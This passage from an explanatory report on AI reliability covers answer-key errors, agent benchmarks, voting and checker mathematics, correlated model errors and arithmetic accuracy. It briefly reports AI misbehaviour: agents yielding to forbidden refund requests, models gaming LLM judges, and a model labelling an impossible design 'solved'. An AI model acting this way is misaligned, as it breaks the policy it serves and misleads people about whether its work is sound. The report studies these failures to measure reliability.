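The exam also shows how hard it is to write a clean answer key. After dropping the families that people found difficult, Kelly and colleagues had 251 left. They discarded 115 of those because the questions were ambiguous, the key was wrong or the variants changed the task. Claude Fable 5.2 later checked the remaining failures and flagged 3% of them as possibly correct. That is about 0.3% of all attempts, or 3,000 in a million, so even this key is far too uncertain to measure an error rate of one in a million.

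### Two years of AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents had become more reliable as they became more accurate. They compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, whose 165 tasks require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The other was the 26 τ-bench airline tasks in which the Amazon audit had found no fault.

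Each agent attempted every task five times. Rabanser and colleagues then gave the agents five rewordings of each task's instructions, changed the format of dates and field names, and made a fifth of tool calls fail at first. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers averaged consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score, but reported safety separately because an average could hide rare but severe failures.

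The overall score rose only slightly over 24 months. Gains were moderate on the airline tasks and close to zero on GAIA, which is more open-ended. An earlier version of the study, which AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper* summarises, found the same pattern over 18 months.

Reliability improved on some dimensions but not others. Most agents handled failing tools and changed formats well, but some did much worse when the instructions were reworded. Calibration improved noticeably, but on GAIA newer agents' confidence was no better at distinguishing completed tasks from failed ones, and for some of the most recent agents it was worse. Large models were often no more consistent than small ones. Recent agents broke fewer rules on the airline tasks, where incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

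Faulty answer keys can distort these measures as well as accuracy scores. Agents looked more overconfident on the full set of 50 airline tasks than on the 26 clean ones, because the key sometimes marked an agent wrong when it was confident and correct.

Rabanser and colleagues designed the overall reliability score to be independent of accuracy, so agents can fail much less often than before even if the score rises only slightly. On the clean airline tasks, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists an accuracy of 20.5% and an overall reliability of 0.70, and its *GPT-5.2* page lists 60.3% and 0.81. GPT-5.2, the newer agent, completed nearly three times as many tasks, but Claude 3 Haiku scored higher on robustness, at 0.98 against 0.92. Robustness compares an agent's accuracy under changed conditions with its accuracy under normal ones, and the accuracy of an agent that rarely succeeds can't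 fall far.

The consistency score has a similar quirk. If an agent improves from never completing a task to completing it half the time, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0. Reliability may therefore lag behind accuracy partly because of how the score is calculated.

### Does reliability follow capability?

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that reliability doesn't need to be measured separately because sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. A model that always succeeds is consistent by definition, and a confidence score of 100% on every answer would be accurate. They agree that this is true of a perfect model, but reply that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder tests.

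Two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in different ways. Users can learn which tasks to keep away from an agent if it always fails the same ones, but not if it fails a different set each time. Kirgis and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo succeeded five times out of five on similar shares of the airline tasks, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when a customer pressed for a refund or upgrade that the policy forbade.

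The results of Humanity's First Exam give the objection some support. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, got 87.2% of single attempts right and scored 54.2% on families, while GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% and 92.4%. The selection of questions may exaggerate this gain, because questions were chosen partly based on the failures of GPT-5.5, a close relative of GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy on single attempts also predicted most of the family score. Four models that got between 83% and 85% of single attempts right had family scores between 42% and 52%, each with a margin of error of about eight points.

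These results are compatible with the slow progress that Rabanser and colleagues found. Family pass^4 doesn't correct for accuracy, so it rises almost automatically when a model makes fewer mistakes. The exam also consists of short questions without tools, and models don't have to state how confident they are. It therefore doesn't show whether more capable models are better at flagging their own errors, which matters to anyone who wants to check only the doubtful answers.

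Kelly and colleagues argue that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks. In nearly every family, a leading model succeeded at least once, and failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others. But one success on any of a family's four questions is a lenient test of ability. On individual questions, even GPT-6.2 Astra had about a 2% chance of failing all four attempts. A model that can count the keys in most pictures but always miscounts them in one has the general skill, yet anyone who asks it about that picture will get a wrong answer.

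More capable models have fewer such failures. GPT-6.2 Astra failed about a sixth as many single attempts as GPT-5.6 Sol, a gain of less than one nine (a tenfold reduction in errors). But to reach one error in a million on questions like these, Astra would need more than four further nines.

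## How much reliability can voting and checking add?

Voting among repeated attempts can reduce a model's error rate from 1% to about one in a million if the attempts fail independently and the right answer is the most common one. Extra votes don't help if the model keeps making the same mistake, but a checker that accepts or rejects each answer may catch it. A checker's value depends mainly on the share of wrong answers it lets through, which ranges from almost none in arithmetic to a third or more when one language model judges another.

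### How voting multiplies the odds

The simplest way to vote is to ask a model the same question a fixed number of times and take the most common answer. A more efficient method, called first-to-ahead-by-k, is to keep asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Easy questions then need just k votes, and only those that get conflicting answers need more.

Suppose that each attempt is right with probability p, that attempts are independent, and that every wrong attempt gives the same rival answer. With k = 3, the right answer might win after the votes right, wrong, right, right, right, which has probability p⁴(1 − p). If we swap every vote, the rival wins instead, with probability p(1 − p)⁴. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))³ times as likely as the second. Every winning sequence has a mirror image with the same ratio, so the odds that the vote picks the right answer are (p/(1 −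 p))^k to 1. As a probability:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If p is 0.99, the odds that a single attempt is right are 99 to 1, and requiring a lead of three votes raises them to 99³, or about 970,000 to 1. At that rate, a task with a million steps that must all be right would still fail about 64% of the time. Requiring a lead of four cuts the failure rate to about 1%.

| Lead required (k) | Error rate per step | Chance that a million-step task fails | Average votes per step |
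|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | nearly 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | nearly 100% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 64% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 1% | 4.1 |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four takes a third more votes and makes errors about a hundred times rarer. Less accurate models need far more votes. To get down to one error in a million, a model that is right 90% of the time needs a lead of seven, and one that is right 60% of the time needs a lead of 35, which takes about 175 votes. If a model is right only 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, voting makes it less reliable. With a required lead of three, the right answer wins only 23% of the time.

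Assuming a single rival answer underestimates how reliable voting is, because wrong answers often differ and split their votes, but assuming that the answers are independent overestimates it, often by a lot.

Voting also requires answers that a program can compare for a match. Two correct computer programs may have almost no lines in common, so counting identical answers does little to identify a correct one. In *DIANOIA* (2026), voting among five attempts added only 2.0 percentage points on a set of programming problems and 0.5 on a test of calling software functions.

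### A million steps without an error

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues applied this kind of voting to the Towers of Hanoi (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*), a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a resting place. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. Reasoning models that Apple had tested on the puzzle failed completely beyond about eight disks, which take at least 255 moves, according to *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary by Cognizant, whose laboratory led the voting work.

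The new system, MAKER, uses a separate call to a small language model, gpt-4.1-mini, for each move. The call receives the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the resulting position. A short prompt contains less that could cause a mistake, and single moves are much cheaper to vote on. Suppose a model gets 99% of moves right. If each call covered 100 moves, most of the sequences would contain a mistake, so usable votes would cost about 2.7 times as much per move as they do with single-move calls. At 1,000 moves per call, they would cost about 23,000 times as much.

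Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes. The model got about one in 1,000 moves wrong. If the error rate were exactly one in 1,000, the formula gives a 65% chance of failing somewhere in the puzzle with a lead of two votes, and about 0.1% with a lead of three.

MAKER also discards any response longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format before it counts as a vote, and generates a new one. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. In one, the model tried to move a disk that had another on top of it, detected that it now had three legal moves where the rules allowed one, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens.

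The system got all 1,048,575 moves right. By the rule of three, a perfect run of that length supports an error rate below about 2.9 per million moves, so even this result doesn't quite demonstrate a rate of one error per million.

With three votes per move, the task took more than three million model calls. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost rises slightly faster than the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that their choice of model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. Some of the more expensive reasoning models would have cost more than the chosen model even if they had never made a mistake.

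The attempts were not fully independent. In a trial on 10,000 random moves, no move went wrong in both of two runs. But in the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance, and discarding suspect outputs removed only some of these cases. Move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. These answers agreed on the move but listed the resulting stack in two different orders, so the wrong votes were divided between two candidates.

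A few lines of ordinary code can solve the Towers of Hanoi perfectly, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge, but they chose the puzzle to test whether language models can carry out very long tasks. A more serious objection is that they gave the model the strategy. Cognizant itself describes the achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan". Every step had one short right answer that the model nearly always found, and the researchers could measure its error rate in advance because they knew all the answers.

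Few real problems come already broken into small steps. In an early extension of the method, agents also worked out how to break a problem down and voted on the breakdown. In tests of multiplying two numbers, the system got every five-digit problem right and 95% of the six-digit ones. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can break into steps small enough for this method.

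### When attempts repeat the same mistake

Suppose a model always gives the same wrong answer to 0.5% of questions and gets the others right 99.9% of the time. It is right on about 99.4% of single attempts. Sampling until one answer leads by three votes would leave about 5,000 errors in a million answers, compared with about 0.2 if the model's errors were independent. Voting fixes the occasional slips, but even requiring a lead of 300 votes would not fix the 0.5% of questions on which every vote goes to the same wrong answer.

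As the number of attempts grows, a vote settles on the model's most common answer, so its accuracy approaches the share of questions on which that answer is right, usually within a few dozen attempts. Bay and Yearick (2026) call this limit the modal ceiling in *When More Sampling Hurts*. The chance that at least one attempt is right (pass@k) can keep rising long after that, but voting provides no way to identify that attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score on Humanity's First Exam, Google's November 2026 benchmark of easy questions. Voting would add little to that score, because the model got most of the questions it missed wrong on nearly every attempt.

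Researchers often express the overlap between attempts as an effective number of votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of attempts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which count as only 2.6 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of attempts counts as more than 3.3. Bay and Yearick caution that this figure describes how precisely repeated attempts measure a model's accuracy. It doesn't show whether a vote will be right, which depends on the most common answer to each question.

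Simple ways of making attempts more varied have had disappointing results. *Model Capability Dominates* assigned the voters different strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, but this did not solve the problem of shared errors. Reasoning before answering can make errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on. Agreement among a model's attempts is therefore weaker evidence that they are right when the model reasons than when it does not. Giving confident answers more weight did not help either, as none of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model reliably beat a plain majority vote.

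Different models' mistakes overlap too, although asking several models seems a better way to get independent opinions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Mistakes overlapped more between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

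Later studies found that models' errors overlap strongly in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77. The study cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

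Voting is limited by how often every model fails at once, which pairwise figures like these don't measure. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that any method that picks one of the models' answers must be wrong whenever they all are. In a simple version of Chen's model, all m models fail on a share π of questions, and on the rest each errs independently with probability α. The chance that all of them are wrong is then π + (1 − π)α^m, which approaches π as m grows. To reach one error in a million by voting, π would have to be below one in a million.

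Chen's measurements are far from that. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, all 67 models tested got the same 17 of 330 problems wrong, or 5.2%. On hard programming problems, all 18 models failed the same five of 63. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model answered correctly, but when Chen removed the options from 79 questions of this kind, all the models failed on ten. Multiple-choice tests hide shared failures because, among dozens of models, at least one usually picks the right letter, if only by luck.

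Some of the failures in mathematics may be grading errors. Chen used a program to compare final answers with a key, and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites a study in which a similar program rejected 10.4% of correct answers to MATH-500 problems. The estimates are also rough because there were so few shared failures. Chen's 95% interval for mathematics runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Still, the true rate would have to be tens of thousands of times lower than estimated to allow only one error in a million.

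Combining models can help when they are about equally good. In Chen's tests, a vote among three such models scored an average of 2.7 percentage points higher than a vote among three attempts by the best one. When the models differed in quality, weak models outvoted strong ones, and three-model votes on the harder questions scored an average of ten points below their best member.

### What a checker adds

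Unlike a vote, a checker can reject an answer that every attempt agrees on. Let a be the share of answers that are right before checking, f the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and r the share of right answers that it accepts. Out of all the answers, a share (1 − a)f is wrong and gets through, and a share ar is right and gets through. The residual error, which is the share of accepted answers that are still wrong, is therefore:

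(1 − a)f / ((1 − a)f + ar)

Suppose the model is right 90% of the time and the checker accepts every right answer, so a = 0.9 and r = 1. Out of a million answers, 100,000 are wrong. If f is 0.01, the checker accepts 1,000 of those along with the 900,000 right ones, so the residual error is 0.11%, or about one in 900. If f is 0.000001, the residual error is about one in nine million. A model that is wrong 10% of the time can therefore meet the one-in-a-million standard if its checker is nearly perfect, but a checker that catches 99% of its mistakes leaves the error rate more than 1,000 times too high.

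*Odds Law* (2026) expresses the same result in odds. Passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by r/f, so in the example, odds of 9 to 1 become 900 to 1 or nine million to 1. To reach one error in a million, a model that is right 90% of the time needs a checker that accepts at most about nine in every million wrong answers. If the model is right 99.9% of the time, the checker can accept about one in every 1,000 wrong answers.

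Rejecting right answers does less damage. If the checker with f = 0.01 rejected half of the right answers, the residual error would only double, to 0.22%. But the system would leave more than half of its questions unanswered or have to try them again.

Retries can undo much of the benefit. Suppose the 10% of wrong answers all come from questions the model never gets right, and the checker has an independent 1% chance of accepting each wrong answer. The residual error is 0.11% with one attempt per question and about 1% with up to ten. With unlimited attempts it returns to 10%, because the checker eventually accepts a wrong answer to every one of those questions.

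Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this problem in programming. They had models retry until a program passed a basic set of tests, then ran a much larger set on it. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the basic tests but failed the larger set, and some of these models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by a stronger model, however many times they retried. When the researchers included a penalty for wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free.

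Real checkers often let through far more than 1% of wrong answers. In one of the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, a language model that checked answers to MATH-500 problems accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. If that checker screened answers from a model that is right 90% of the time, 4.3% of the answers it accepted would still be wrong. Some checkers are also easy to fool. Language models acting as judges have approved responses that consisted of a single colon, and a model in training can learn to produce whatever its judge accepts.

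A better model with the same checker does not always give a lower residual error. As the model improves, f can rise because the remaining mistakes are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker with no answer key that accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong answers and 83% of a stronger model's.

Models are particularly bad at catching their own mistakes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured how much accuracy rose when only the answers accepted by a checker were counted. This gain was smallest when a model checked itself and largest when the checker came from a different family of models. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or closely related models. *Verification Mirage* (2026) studied questions about medical images and found that the odds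 of a self-check being mistaken were 56 times higher when the original answer was wrong than when it was right.

Adding judges brings back the problem of shared mistakes. If two independent judges each accept one in 100 wrong answers, both will accept the same wrong answer one time in 10,000. But if the second accepts half of the wrong answers the first let through, both will accept one in 200. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a panel of nine leading models was worth about two independent votes.

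### Ranking domains by how well answers can be checked

Because f matters so much, the best guide to how reliable AI can become in a domain may be how well someone can check its answers, rather than how good today's models are.

| Kind of check | Examples | What limits the residual error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact and cheap | Arithmetic, Sudoku, formal proof | Whether the question given to the checker is the one the user meant |
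| Slow, costly or incomplete | Facts, most software | Errors in sources, gaps in tests, the price of checking |
| No agreed answer | Borderline triage cases | Disagreement about which answers are wrong |

**Some checks are exact and fast.** A program can confirm a product or a completed Sudoku grid almost instantly, and it accepts practically no wrong answers. A proof checker does the same for proofs written in a formal language. Stroebl and colleagues count proof checkers among the few checkers that never accept a wrong answer, so a system can safely keep trying until a proof passes. Lu and colleagues found that mathematical and logical problems also gain the most when the checker is only a language model.

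The remaining risk is checking the wrong thing, such as a miscopied number or a formal statement that differs from the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translated answers into formal statements and tried to prove them. Of the answers it accepted, 15.5% were wrong.

**Slow, costly or incomplete checks.** Programmers usually check software by running it on a limited set of tests, and a faulty program may pass them all. In one study in the same review, an attacker searched for faulty repairs that would pass the tests, and found one for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Better tests lower f, but somebody has to write them, and they can contain mistakes too.

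Facts vary more in how hard they are to check. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) distinguishes false claims that are easy to detect, for instance because they contradict a well-indexed fact, from those that take about as much expertise to detect as to answer correctly. A database can confirm the capital of a country in milliseconds, while a historian may need a day to confirm an obscure date. Users gain little from asking the AI if they have to look up each answer themselves, so the system has to do the checking, at a price somebody will pay for every answer. The check can't be more accurate than the sources it relies on. If the system can't complete the check, it can still decline to answer.

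**No agreed answer.** The formula assumes that every answer is either right or wrong. In medical triage, that holds for clear emergencies, but if competent clinicians disagree about a borderline case, a, f and r have no definite values for it. A panel of clinicians could settle each case by vote, and an AI could learn to match the panel very closely. But if a second, equally qualified panel would have decided 1% of the cases differently, an error rate of one in a million would have no clear meaning, because nobody could say which panel was right about that 1%.

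Later events give some evidence of whether the AI was right. If a patient it sent home collapses the next day, that suggests it underestimated how urgent the case was. But such evidence comes too late to prevent the mistake, and it is incomplete, because a patient who recovers after urgent treatment might have recovered without it.

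## Can AI do arithmetic without mistakes?

An AI system can do arithmetic as reliably as a calculator if it has an ordinary program do the calculation. A language model that works out the digits itself is less reliable, although the best models of late 2026 rarely make mistakes with numbers of ordinary length. In both cases, the model may first have to work out which calculation the user needs, and the tests of that skill are far too small to establish an error rate below one in a million.

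A model can do arithmetic by answering immediately, by reasoning in writing first, or by using a calculator or running code.

### Adding long numbers

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google (2026) gave several leading models 10,000 additions each, with 100 random pairs of numbers at every length from one digit to 100. They asked for just the answer, though models such as GPT-5 may still have reasoned first. They marked leniently, counting a response as correct if the right sum appeared anywhere in it.

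Every model working without code became much less accurate as the numbers grew longer, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Wrong carries and misaligned numbers together accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's wrong answers, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were what Bie and colleagues call close carry errors, which occur next to a column that adds up to 9 or 10. In 346 + 251, the tens column is 4 + 5 = 9, so nothing carries and the answer is 597, but a model that carries a 1 anyway answers 697. In 346 + 261, the tens column is 4 + 6 = 10, so a 1 carries and the answer is 607, but a model that misses the carry answers 507.

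When people add from right to left, they work out each carry before they need it, but a model that answers at once writes the leftmost digit first. To start writing the answer to 346 + 251, it must first determine whether 46 + 51 reaches 100. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found signs that a small model, Qwen3-4B, estimates this instead of working it out exactly. On a scale where the model should carry at 1 or above, 46 + 51 comes to 0.97 and 46 + 61 comes to 1.07, so a small error can put the estimate on the wrong side of 1. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.05, the model would wrongly carry for 46 + 51 about 27% of the time, but almost never when the remaining digits came to 0.5. When the model added three ten-digit numbers, its errors did cluster near the thresholds for carrying.

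If models add in this way, greater precision can't make them reliable for numbers of every length. In 49,999 + 50,000, the digits after the first add up to 0.9999 of the amount needed to carry a 1, and longer numbers can come even closer.

### Misaligned numbers and the (1 − p)^n model

Most errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were misalignment errors, in which the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 = 679,011, but if the first number shifts one place to the left, the sum becomes 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006.

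How models split text into tokens helps to explain these errors. GPT-5 splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78. The token 456 stands for 45,600, but it would stand for 456,000 if the number had one more digit, so the model has to work out each token's place value from what follows it. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no short token at the end. Claude Opus 4.1, which also seems to use three-digit groups, most often shifted a number by three places, the length of one token. The Gemini models appear to read digits one at a time, and usually shifted a number by one place.

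Models that split numbers into single digits made more misalignment errors overall, so splitting numbers this way does not solve the problem. Three-digit groups may prevent some errors and cause others.

Carry errors followed a simpler pattern. If the model gets each close carry wrong independently with probability p, a sum with n close carries is correct with probability (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for a run of n test answers. About a fifth of columns in a random sum produce a close carry, so a 75-digit sum has about 15. If p is 1%, the model gets 86% of 75-digit sums right (0.99^15) and 98% of ten-digit sums, which have about two close carries. To make at most one mistake in a million ten-digit sums, it would have to get no more than one close carry in two million wrong.

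Bie and colleagues tested this formula on sums with 15 close carries by counting how many carries each model got right before its first carry error. The counts were often close to the prediction, although several models did better than predicted on the last close carry. Voting on each small step, as MAKER did in the Towers of Hanoi, could lower p, but only if a model that gets a carry wrong would usually get it right on another attempt.

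Multiplication involves many more steps. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) measured difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits by the number of nonzero digits. By this measure, 47 × 36 scores 16, and a product of two five-digit numbers without zeros scores 100. The models' accuracy was often close to zero on problems that scored above 100.

Multiplication errors can also be hard to notice. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested small models on 16,991 products. When one of the models, Qwen3.5-2B, was wrong, its answer was off by only 1.1% on average. A user who checked only whether the answer was roughly the right size would accept most of these errors. The errors did not cluster near carry thresholds as they do in addition. When the model got a tens digit wrong, its digit and the correct one were usually both even or both odd.

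### The zero-error horizon

Users can't tell from an average score which calculations they can trust. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) measured a model's zero-error horizon, the largest size for which it correctly solves every problem of that size or smaller. For multiplication, the size is the larger of the two factors.

GPT-5.2 had a horizon of 126 for multiplication when told to answer with only the number. It got all 15,876 products with factors from 1 to 126 right, but gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414. Its horizon was much shorter on other simple tasks. For example, when asked whether a string of 0s and 1s contained an odd or even number of 1s, it was right on every string of up to four digits but wrong on 11000.

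Average accuracy can hide such gaps. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, correctly computed 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99, but its horizon was only 42. A smaller model in the same family failed on 1 × 21.

The horizon depends on the wording of the question as well as on the model. When Sato worded the same multiplications in five different ways, Qwen2.5-14B's horizon ranged from 26 to 43. So although GPT-5.2 made no mistakes up to 126 in the test, it might still make some when a multiplication comes up in the middle of a conversation. Sato suggests testing several wordings and using the lowest horizon when safety matters.

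### Reasoning in writing

Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, and leading models now often reason before they answer. Writing out the steps lets a model add from right to left, so it can work out each carry before the digit that depends on it. But each extra step can also introduce a mistake.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) compared three methods for having models do 35-digit sums. With its built-in reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B got 26% right when it answered directly, 14% when it wrote out reasoning in its own way, and 39% when it followed a fixed procedure one column at a time. By the (1 − p)^n formula, 39% over 35 columns means it got about 97% of columns right. Most of the other models did better with at least one of the other methods than with the fixed procedure.

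More reasoning can also lower accuracy on easier problems. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) tested Gemini 3 on basic number tasks such as adding, comparing and converting. When Ni raised the model's reasoning effort from minimal to high, accuracy on longer numbers rose from 63.4% to 85.0%, but accuracy on shorter ones fell from 92.5% to 86.4%. The model also used 21 times as many tokens.

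Carries remain difficult even when a model writes out the steps. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), models got at least 96.8% of sums right when a carry ran through every column, but only 66% to 74% when the digits merely looked as though they would cause a long run of carries. Models also make simpler mistakes. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes a model that added 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 5 + 3 + 4 + 6 and got 32 instead of 28. In another case, a model listed the right numbers but added one of them twice.

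Leading models of late 2026 do far better. *Sketchpad*, a November 2026 paper, compares a small model built for exact arithmetic with larger models set to high reasoning effort. The larger models attempted sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of 2- to 20-digit numbers, with 20 problems at each length.

| Model | Sums right | Products right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 97 of 100 | 120 of 120 |
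| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 96 of 100 | 120 of 120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 87 of 100 | 120 of 120 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, open model) | 50 of 100 | 99 of 120 |

The top three models made mistakes only on sums of the two longest lengths. Gemini 4 Argon got only nine of the 20 longest sums right. The models probably worked without code, because a short program would have added even 1,000-digit numbers exactly.

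In *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal test updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each attempted seven multiplication problems five times and made no mistakes. The largest problem multiplied two nine-digit numbers.

These models are probably more accurate than people, who get about 1.5% of five-digit multiplications wrong. But the tests are much too small to show that the models are as reliable as a calculator. Each of the top three models in the *Sketchpad* comparison got all 180 problems right, excluding sums of the two longest lengths. By the rule of three, that supports an error rate below about 1.7%, or 17,000 in a million.

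### Calling a calculator or running code

In Bie and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution usually wrote a short Python script to add the numbers, and was the only system that avoided the steep fall in accuracy. It still made some mistakes when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result.

A model may skip the tool when a sum looks easy, which Sato warns can happen with small multiplications. Even rare lapses matter when the target is one error in a million. If a model does one sum in 1,000 without the tool and gets one in 1,000 of those wrong, that alone causes one error in a million and leaves no room for errors from any other source.

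The model can also send the tool the wrong calculation. *Evidence First, Arithmetic Second* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about documents. The model picks out the relevant facts and writes an expression, which ordinary code evaluates to 40 digits. The code always gives the same result for the same expression, but the model can choose the wrong quantities or the wrong operation. It might count a promised payment as one already made.

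Sometimes the model first has to read the numbers from a picture or a recording. Balter and colleagues found that models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, and that most failures came from the multiplication that followed. If a calculator did the multiplying, misreadings would make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

The program itself has limits, as a calculator does. The hardest problem in *LLM Mental Math* was 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. The correct answer ends in 269, but JavaScript's ordinary number format can't hold that many digits and stores a value ending in 264. The original May 2025 answer key contained this rounding error, so the finding that no model could solve the problem is unreliable. A model that writes code can make the same mistake by choosing an unsuitable number format.

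After the tool returns the right result, the model can still give a different answer, a failure that *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) calls "Tool Ignored". Something similar happens when models copy numbers from their own written work. In *The Readout Shortcut* (2026), researchers added a wrong number to a small model's worked solution, and the model gave that number as its final answer in 87% of trials. In one example, the working led to 72, but the model answered 45.

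### Everyday calculations in words

Most people who ask an AI for a calculation describe a situation and leave the model to work out the sum. *The ORCA Benchmark*, by Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, tested this with 500 problems on subjects such as finance, health and physics. In October 2025 the researchers gave the problems to five models through the models' own websites and apps. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 63.0% correct, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst, with 45.2%. Most of the researchers work for Omni Calculator, which runs online calculators and so has an interest in the result.

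The marking was strict, so Gemini lost the mark when it correctly worked out a body mass index of 31.874 but rounded it to 31.8 instead of 31.9. Rounding and precision accounted for 34.7% of all errors. If Herambourg and colleagues had forgiven all of these, Grok 4 would have come first with about 77%.

Another 33.4% of errors were miscalculations, which a calculator tool should largely prevent. In 29.9% of errors, the model used the wrong formula, made a wrong assumption or misread the values in the question. These errors affected about 14% of all answers, which would have been wrong even with perfect calculation and rounding.

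Some of those answers were wrong only because the question left something out. One problem asked for the adult weight of a puppy that weighs 3 kg at six weeks. The answer key gave 26 kg (about 57 pounds), the result of dividing the weight by the age in weeks and multiplying by 52. DeepSeek V3.2 assumed that a puppy of that age has reached a quarter of its adult weight, and answered about 26 pounds (12 kg). Both methods are rules of thumb, and the question did not give the breed.

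A retirement problem shows the same weakness more clearly. A person aged 35 has $40,000, saves $500 a month and earns 7% a year, compounded annually, until the age of 67. The answer key gives $1,009,919.76, and Grok 4 answered $1,056,211.38. Herambourg and colleagues blamed an error in the growth of the original $40,000, but that error was only about $48. Grok's answer is correct to the cent if each year's $6,000 is added at the start of the year, whereas the key's figure is based on adding it at the end. The problem doesn't specify which, and the choice changes the answer by more than $46,000.

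A model that calculates well may still set up problems badly. In Ni's tests, Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning scored 92.5% on basic tasks with shorter numbers, compared with 76.6% for GPT-5.4. But on school word problems with altered numbers, GPT-5.4 scored 96.8% and Gemini scored 26.4%.

In medicine, too, many mistakes come before the calculation. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 48 kinds of medical calculation in which ChatGPT without tools was wrong in about a third of trials. Calculators built for each task made it more accurate than general code did, perhaps because they already contain the right formula. But the model still has to pick the right calculator, and according to other research cited in the paper, most errors in that choice come from misunderstanding.

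A language model may give a number for a problem that has no answer, where a calculator would show an error message. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reports tests of 12 models on steel beams and spinning disks in October 2026. In some problems the stated load was more than the beam could bear, so one of the requested results did not exist. Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted most of these beams, even some with loads 30% over the limit, although they could calculate the limit very precisely when asked for it separately. In one case, Opus 5 stated that the load was too great but still gave a result and labelled the problem "solved", so any software that relied on the label would have passed the impossible design on.

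Some newer models did much better. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs and none of the 70 possible ones, and GPT-6-Astra missed only one impossible design. These results cover only two kinds of engineering problem, and 140 correct judgements in a row can only show that the error rate is probably below about 2%.

### Which part of the task meets the standard

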